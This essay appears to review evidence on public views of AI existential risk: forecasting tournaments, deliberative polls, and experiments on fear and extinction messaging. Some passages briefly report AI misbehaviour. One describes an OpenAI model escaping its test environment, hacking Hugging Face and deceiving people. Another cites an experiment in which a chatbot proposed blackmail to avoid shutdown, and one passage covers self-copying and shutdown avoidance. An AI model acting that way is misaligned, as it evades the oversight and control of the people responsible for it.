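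The failure to agree suggests that people who already know a subject are hard to move. By contrast, ordinary Americans changed their answers on most climate questions within two months, and the median estimate of AI risk among the Harvard audience rose from 50% to 70% at one event, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. The failure to agree doesn't show that deliberation made anyone less accurate. If the superforecasters were right about AI, moving towards the experts would have made them less accurate.

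The tournament's short-term questions were meant to help show which group to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 of 172 questions to resolve. Experts were more accurate than superforecasters on AI progress. For example, AI won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which experts had given an 8.6% chance and superforecasters 2.3%. But across all subjects the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals in both failed to beat a simple rule that extended current trends.

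People who forecast the short-term questions well were no more or less worried about extinction than people who forecast them badly. These results therefore give little support for dismissing the warnings because superforecasters are relaxed, or for accepting them because the experts were less wrong about mathematics. Combining forecasts improved accuracy more than being in either group did. The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, which is a large improvement.

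### What still divides the two camps

In 2023 the institute tried again with a smaller and more intensive exercise. It brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics to find out where they disagreed. The worried group ended with a median estimate of 20% for an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the sceptics with 0.12%. Neither group moved much towards the other, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*.

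The participants also looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether independent testers would find, before 2030, that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They estimated that even this answer would close only about 1 percentage point of the 20-point gap. If those estimates are right, a few more years of evidence won't produce agreement.

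The camps were much closer when the question covered the next thousand years and a wider range of harms. The sceptics then gave a median probability of 30%, and the worried group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low wellbeing. Much of their dispute may therefore be about how soon the harm would come, though the wider range of harms could also explain the smaller gap.

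### Who takes part, and what they read

Few people accept an invitation to deliberate. The Swiss organisers wrote to 7,000 randomly chosen people, and 177 (2.5%) were willing to give up four days. These volunteers were more likely to have a degree than other survey respondents. The EPFL AI Center partly corrected for this when it drew the final 40, but organisers can't easily correct for an unusual interest in AI. The persuasion tournament had a similar problem. About 42% of its experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, in which worry about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

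*Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (2025) reports that people are less willing to join a discussion that AI helps to run, particularly if they consider AI risky. Stanford used an AI-assisted platform for its forum on AI agents, so some of the people most worried about AI may have stayed away.

Briefing materials can bias the result without containing anything false. The Swiss members rated the organisers' neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, but people may not notice what a briefing leaves out. The talks on the first day covered how AI works, what it costs to develop, Swiss projects, data security and regulation, and the organisers don't mention loss of control in their account of them. That might help explain why the issue dropped off the list.

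Balance is also harder to define for a probability than for a policy. A briefing on nuclear power can give each side one page, but if a briefing on AI risk gave one page to people who put the chance of extinction at 0.01% and another to people who put it at 99.9%, readers might come away thinking the chance was about 50%.

Discussion can also make people more extreme. In 2005 David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie had small groups of liberals from Boulder, Colorado, and separate groups of conservatives from Colorado Springs discuss climate change and two other subjects. The liberals became more liberal and the conservatives more conservative. This happens mostly when people talk to others who already agree, which is why deliberative polls mix their groups at random and supply arguments from both sides. The average gap between the parties shrank in both of Fishkin's American polls. But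 almost everyone in the climate poll moved in the same direction, and the control group received neither the briefing nor the discussion, so the comparison can't separate the effect of good arguments from that of social pressure.

Averages can also hide how individuals' views change. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) ranks people by their views on an issue and measures how much they change places. If everyone shifts by the same amount, the average moves but the ranking stays the same.

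Cost used to be a serious obstacle to deliberation, since few organisations can afford to fly 523 people to Dallas, but it matters less online. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023) describes a process that involved more than 1,500 people over two weeks for around $10,000, or less than $7 each. It produced guidelines for AI systems that 75% to 81% of people supported. This is a cheap way to find common ground, but people who agree with each other can still be wrong about the risk.

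### Whether concern comes to track scale

No deliberation study seems to have measured scope neglect directly. Participants in the climate poll were more worried after discussion, but the poll didn't test whether they had become better at distinguishing a large disaster from a small one.

Deliberation may improve these judgements somewhat, because deliberators compare policies side by side, which helped the federal officials, and have time to ask what a large number means. But the officials' improvement didn't last, and any improvement from deliberation may also fade once people go home.

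The nearest evidence on valuation comes from mock juries, and it is discouraging. In a study published in 2000, Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman asked more than 3,000 people to decide how much companies should pay in punitive damages, first alone and then in juries of six. Discussion usually raised the amount above what the median juror had wanted. In 27% of cases, the jury awarded at least as much as its most severe member had proposed beforehand. Discussion also made awards less predictable. If people discussing AI behave like these jurors, a group could become far more alarmed without getting better at distinguishing a thousand deaths from a billion.

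A deliberative poll could test whether deliberation makes people more sensitive to scale by asking different participants about AI disasters of different sizes, before and after the discussion. If deliberation has this effect, the gap in concern between larger and smaller disasters should grow more among participants than in a control group that doesn't deliberate. The poll would need hundreds of people for each disaster size, so an assembly of 40 would be too small, but an online forum could be large enough.

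## What experiments on AI risk messages have found

Campaigners who want the public to take AI danger seriously usually have only a headline, a video or a few minutes with a stranger in the street, and they disagree about what to say. Some want to say plainly that AI could kill everyone. Others would rather talk about jobs and children, which people already worry about. Some critics think any talk of extinction does harm because it draws attention away from what AI is doing now. Experiments offer evidence on all of these views, but hardly any have measured whether the messages change what people do.

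### Whether extinction crowds out other worries

In 2023 the editors of the journal Nature urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. *Big bang, low bar* quotes their complaint that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". If they were right, reading about extinction should make people less concerned about problems such as biased software and fake news.

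*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines, each with a few opening lines, about AI as a catastrophic danger. Others read five about present harms or five about benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in content but not in writing quality.

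The catastrophe headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. That is a small change, though five headlines are a small dose. The effects of the same headlines on people's views of present harms were less consistent:

| What people rated about present harms | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
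|---|---|---|
| AI could cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| They are likely within ten years (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| They would have a large impact (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

A negative change would indicate distraction, and there is only one. It narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of hypotheses, and the third, larger experiment did not reproduce it. The only change that remained significant after the correction was an increase (+0.18). So reading about extinction doesn't seem to reduce people's concern about other AI harms, much as the pandemic didn't reduce their worry about climate change.

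These findings don't fully answer the critics, some of whom are more concerned about institutions than about individual readers. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Even if a person can worry about two things at once, a parliamentary committee that devotes its only AI hearing to extinction has no hearing left for the software employers use in hiring.

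Another result from the third experiment looks like scope neglect. Participants rated how large an impact various outcomes would have if they happened, and gave catastrophic outcomes about the same score as present harms, though they thought the catastrophic ones were less likely. But the scale stopped at 10, which left little room above a serious harm, so some participants may have known that the catastrophic outcomes were worse.

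### Jobs and children, or everyone

Trippenbach and colleagues think campaigners should mostly leave extinction out of their messages. In October 2025 they tested 18 short messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. They wanted to find out which messages would make people sign a petition or contact a representative. Each person answered 15 questions, and for each one picked the most and least compelling of four messages.

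Messages about jobs did best overall, followed by those about children. Weapons of mass destruction ranked in the middle, and extinction ranked last. Extinction was the worst or second-worst theme in most groups, but it ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

Because people choose between messages, this method can rank them but can't show whether any of them works. One theme would have come last even if all 18 had made people more eager to sign a petition. The test didn't include a comparison group that saw no messages, or give anyone an actual petition to sign.

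Three messages are also a small sample of what could be said about a theme. One unpopular message about an AI therapist lowered the ranking of the whole mental health theme, while people picked the theme's other two messages as the best about as often as the worst. Better-written warnings about extinction might also have ranked higher.

The winning theme, the threat to jobs, can be compelling without leading people to political action. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about their jobs but rarely connected the danger with politics. They tended to think it was up to them to retrain.

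Trippenbach and colleagues attribute their ranking to people's avoidance of death, their poor grasp of exponential growth, and the "self-reference effect", the tendency to remember information better when it relates to one's own life. Their test measured none of these, and they acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence of them in the case of AI. Participants may instead have thought that losing a job to AI was more likely than dying from it.

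All four authors work in advocacy or communications. Two are at the Seismic Foundation, which The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) describes as a group of marketing veterans now focused on AI safety. The others are at Blue State, a campaign agency, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. The authors recommend the sort of campaign that such organisations run. But they worry about extinction themselves, so they had no obvious reason to hope that warnings about it would do badly.

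They still want to prevent extinction, and they hope that anger about present harms will produce laws that also reduce that risk. For example, after several teenagers who had confided in chatbots killed themselves, a legislature might require companies to test AI systems before release, submit to outside audits and protect whistleblowers. The same rules could help catch a system capable of escaping human control.

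But Trippenbach and colleagues concede that the anger might just as easily lead only to an age limit for chatbots. A parent who wants to keep a 14-year-old away from AI companions has no particular reason to care how a laboratory tests its most advanced model. Messages about jobs could even backfire. If slowing AI development eliminated construction jobs or caused a recession, people who had joined the cause to protect their jobs might want to speed it up again.

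Most voters already seem to support rules for advanced AI. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a poll of 1,007 likely voters by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, asked about mandatory safety standards whose stated purpose included stopping AI from creating bioweapons or evading human control. Respondents preferred the standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%, and to a ban on more powerful systems by 66% to 21%. Mentioning extreme dangers evidently didn't put most of them off. No comparison group saw the same standards justified with arguments about jobs or children, so the poll doesn't show which argument works better.

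The poll does show that support for a ban depends on the alternative. When the alternative was a local data centre with no AI-specific rules, 57% wanted a ban, but support fell to 38% when the data centre would have safeguards. A campaign that measured only the first number could badly misjudge what its supporters wanted.

### When something has already happened

Focus groups in the summer of 2026 suggest that warnings of catastrophe can be persuasive if people hear about a real event first. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of sessions in which conservative and liberal men and women turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened to a script. The first script cited Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei to support its warnings of catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

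Between the rounds, the full story came out about an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment, hacked the platform Hugging Face and deceived people. Engagious, a consultancy, replaced the three executives in the second script with this story. Most participants hadn't heard about the incident, and many were horrified. Dangers that had sounded like scaremongering in July now seemed plausible, including to conservatives.

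This is what Slovic would predict, since an incident gives people something to picture, but an incident would also persuade someone who doubted the risk. The comparison is also rough, because Engagious changed other parts of the script at the same time, including an admission that the danger sounds like science fiction, and it reports impressions instead of numbers. Participants in the first round had supported all six proposed policies whether or not they feared a catastrophe, so the story may have changed what they feared more than which policies they supported.

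Trippenbach and colleagues ran their test before public interest in warnings of extinction had grown. They wrote that such warnings had attracted little interest, which was much less true a year later. By April 2026, the trailer for *The AI Doc*, a documentary about AI risk, had 5.8 million views on YouTube, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Videos on the channel of ControlAI, a British campaign group, had drawn only about 8,000 views, but a single paid collaboration with a popular YouTuber brought 1.6 million views.

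So a video about extinction can hold a mass audience to the end. It is unclear whether the subject also mobilises people, and AI still ranked near the bottom of voters' priorities that summer. The test of 18 messages is worth repeating now that people have more information to judge by.

### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. He made his case for about 13 minutes. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising counterarguments he had collected beforehand, and the audience asked questions for another 13. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compares the survey answers that 89 of the roughly 180 people in the room gave before and after the event.

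The rise in the median estimate from 50% to 70% makes the evening sound more persuasive than it was. People chose from ranges such as 40–60% and 60–80%, so the median could move only by jumping a whole range. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 stayed in the same range, 29 moved up and 6 moved down. Those who knew least about the subject moved the most:

| How much they had heard before | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
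|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The fall among experts amounts to two people, but it fits with other evidence that well-informed people are hard to persuade. When Field gave AI experts short readings on AI safety, their concern rose slightly, and the rise could have been due to chance.

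The Harvard audience had chosen to attend a talk about a book with an alarming title, and 93% of them already agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority. There was no control group, such as an audience for a sceptic's talk. Some people may have raised their estimates because they sensed what the speaker wanted, although the survey was anonymous. Soares and Kestin wrote the paper, so the speaker helped evaluate his own talk. Nobody checked whether the change lasted.

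In an informal survey, about 500 Americans estimated the risk from AI, read one of eleven short arguments and estimated the risk again. 20% gave a higher figure the second time, 15% a lower one and 65% the same one, and the average rise was about 1.3 percentage points. One of the eleven was a control that claimed only that AI might contribute a lot to making music, and participants rated it the third most compelling argument that AI threatens humanity.

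People who call an argument compelling may therefore mean little more than that it was clear or agreeable. The argument from expert opinion did worst at raising estimates, perhaps because it gave the experts' figure as about 5%, which was below the median participant's starting estimate of 11%.

Campaigners' tests tend to rely on people to report how much their views have changed. In the pilot study in *Effective AI Outreach*, people spent three minutes reading an article about superintelligence, and 79% then said they were more concerned. *We've automated x-risk-pilling people* describes a chatbot that argues that AI is dangerous and asks users how far it changed their minds. Its developer worries that the users who answer aren't typical. Some AI safety researchers also gave it favourable ratings, which is odd because they presumably agreed with it already.

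A volunteer who campaigned in New York in the spring of 2026 for Alex Bores, a congressional candidate with a record on AI safety, reported that about 90% of voters who stopped were willing to have a full conversation about AI. In some 160 hours of canvassing for various candidates since 2020, the volunteer had never seen an issue received so well. But people who stop to talk to a canvasser are self-selected, and the volunteer spoke of "losing control" of AI and seldom mentioned extinction. The volunteer also avoided telling people that everyone would die soon, thinking it would discourage them. One reader of the account objected that voters who agree with talk of "losing control" are probably thinking of how companies, employers and governments use AI.

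### Fear, with and without something to do

Health campaigners have argued for decades about whether frightening people discourages them. According to *Appeal to fear in health care*, Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach found in 1953 that people might respond to an alarming message by losing interest, playing down the threat or becoming hostile to the speaker.

The communication researcher Kim Witte later proposed a model of when this happens. *Effects of immediate and distant health consequences*, a study of warning labels on sweets, describes the model's first steps. People first judge how serious a threat is and how likely it is to affect them. They ignore the message if the threat seems small, but if it seems large, they feel afraid and then judge how well the recommended action would work.

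According to *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions*, people who believe they can do something effective about a danger tend to do it, for instance by getting vaccinated. Those who don't believe this try to reduce their fear instead, by avoiding the subject or deciding that the message is nonsense. If that happened with AI, an outsider could easily think that frightened people felt nothing.

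The evidence supports Witte's model only in part. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) pooled 248 samples, with more than 27,000 people in total, from experiments run between 1962 and 2014. On average, frightening messages modestly shifted attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction (d = 0.29). They worked better when they included advice that promised to help, but they also worked without it, although Witte's model suggests that such messages should often have failed or made things worse. Dolores Albarracín, one of the researchers, told the University of Illinois that there were "no identifiable circumstances under which they backfire".

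*Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes a continuing dispute in which Gerjo Kok and colleagues argue that fear works only in rare cases. Whether fear works also depends on the outcome measured. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found that fear changed attitudes more readily than intentions. Only one study checked whether people had got vaccinated, and it found that the frightening message made no difference.

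Nearly all of this research concerns dangers that people can reduce for themselves, for example by getting a tetanus jab. Writing to a senator about AI protects people only if thousands of others write too, the senator listens and the law works. Fear may therefore be less effective at getting people to act on AI than at getting them vaccinated, even if Tannenbaum and colleagues are right.

People in the Engagious sessions had this kind of doubt. The script ended with specific policies, such as requiring a "kill switch" to turn off an AI system in a crisis. Liberals were receptive to these policies, and conservatives were more receptive to them than to the general idea of more regulation. But some liberals expected companies to flout the rules or government to enforce them badly, and one woman asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?"

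A message can also fail before its audience considers efficacy. In November 2026 MIRI launched an advertising campaign, including a cinema video, that urged people to refuse the risks of superintelligence. In *rcc's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, rcc (2026) complained that the video appealed to viewers' feelings about losing everything they love without explaining why superintelligence would take it away. Most people already think extinction would be bad, but on Witte's model, a viewer who sees no connection between extinction and a computer program will judge the threat to be small and ignore the message.

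### Informing people, or working on them

The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that Drew Spartz, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety, made one about an experiment in which a chatbot suggested it could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. Hardly anyone watched it at first. He changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", based on a detail deep in the research paper, and the video then got 10 million views. The detail came from a simulation, not an actual murder.

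There is a decent argument for making messages about AI risk vivid. If people feel about as much for a billion deaths as for a thousand, a dry statistic leaves them with far too weak an impression, and a film that makes them picture the deaths may bring their feelings closer to the facts. But estimates of the risk run from almost nothing to near certainty, so nobody knows how strong the feeling ought to be. A good film about a one-in-a-million danger would also be just as frightening as one about a real emergency.

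That suggests a rough test of whether a message informs or manipulates. An honest message should become less alarming if the danger turns out to be smaller, so it has to tell the audience roughly how likely the harm is and who disputes it. The title with "murder" in it fails this test because it would attract as many viewers whatever the risk was. Balance is hard to judge, though. *The AI Doc* included people with different views, and Techdirt's *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance* accused it of making extreme views look respectable.

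Messages about concrete harms can also mislead. Trippenbach and colleagues note that news of a teenager's suicide makes people think such deaths are more common than they may be, but still recommend vivid stories of present-day harms to raise AI's salience, "regardless of how common they may be". Campaigners can also mislead people by hiding their aims. A campaigner who fears extinction can fairly ask a worried parent to support a law on testing chatbots if the law really would protect children. But the campaigner is using the parent if the law would do little for children and the campaigner keeps quiet about the real purpose.

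AI may soon make vivid messages much easier to produce. *The As-If Machine* (2026) describes a system that works with people to write stories about how a distant policy risk would affect their own lives, and finds that the stories make the risk feel closer. In an experiment on science funding, some participants became so absorbed in their own predicament that they lost sight of the policy. The researchers think people are less open to manipulation when they help write a story than when they only read one, but that some danger remains.

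Campaigners could cheaply check whether their messages mislead people by asking them afterwards what they believe. If many of Spartz's viewers think that a chatbot has killed somebody, then even if the cause is good, the video misled them.
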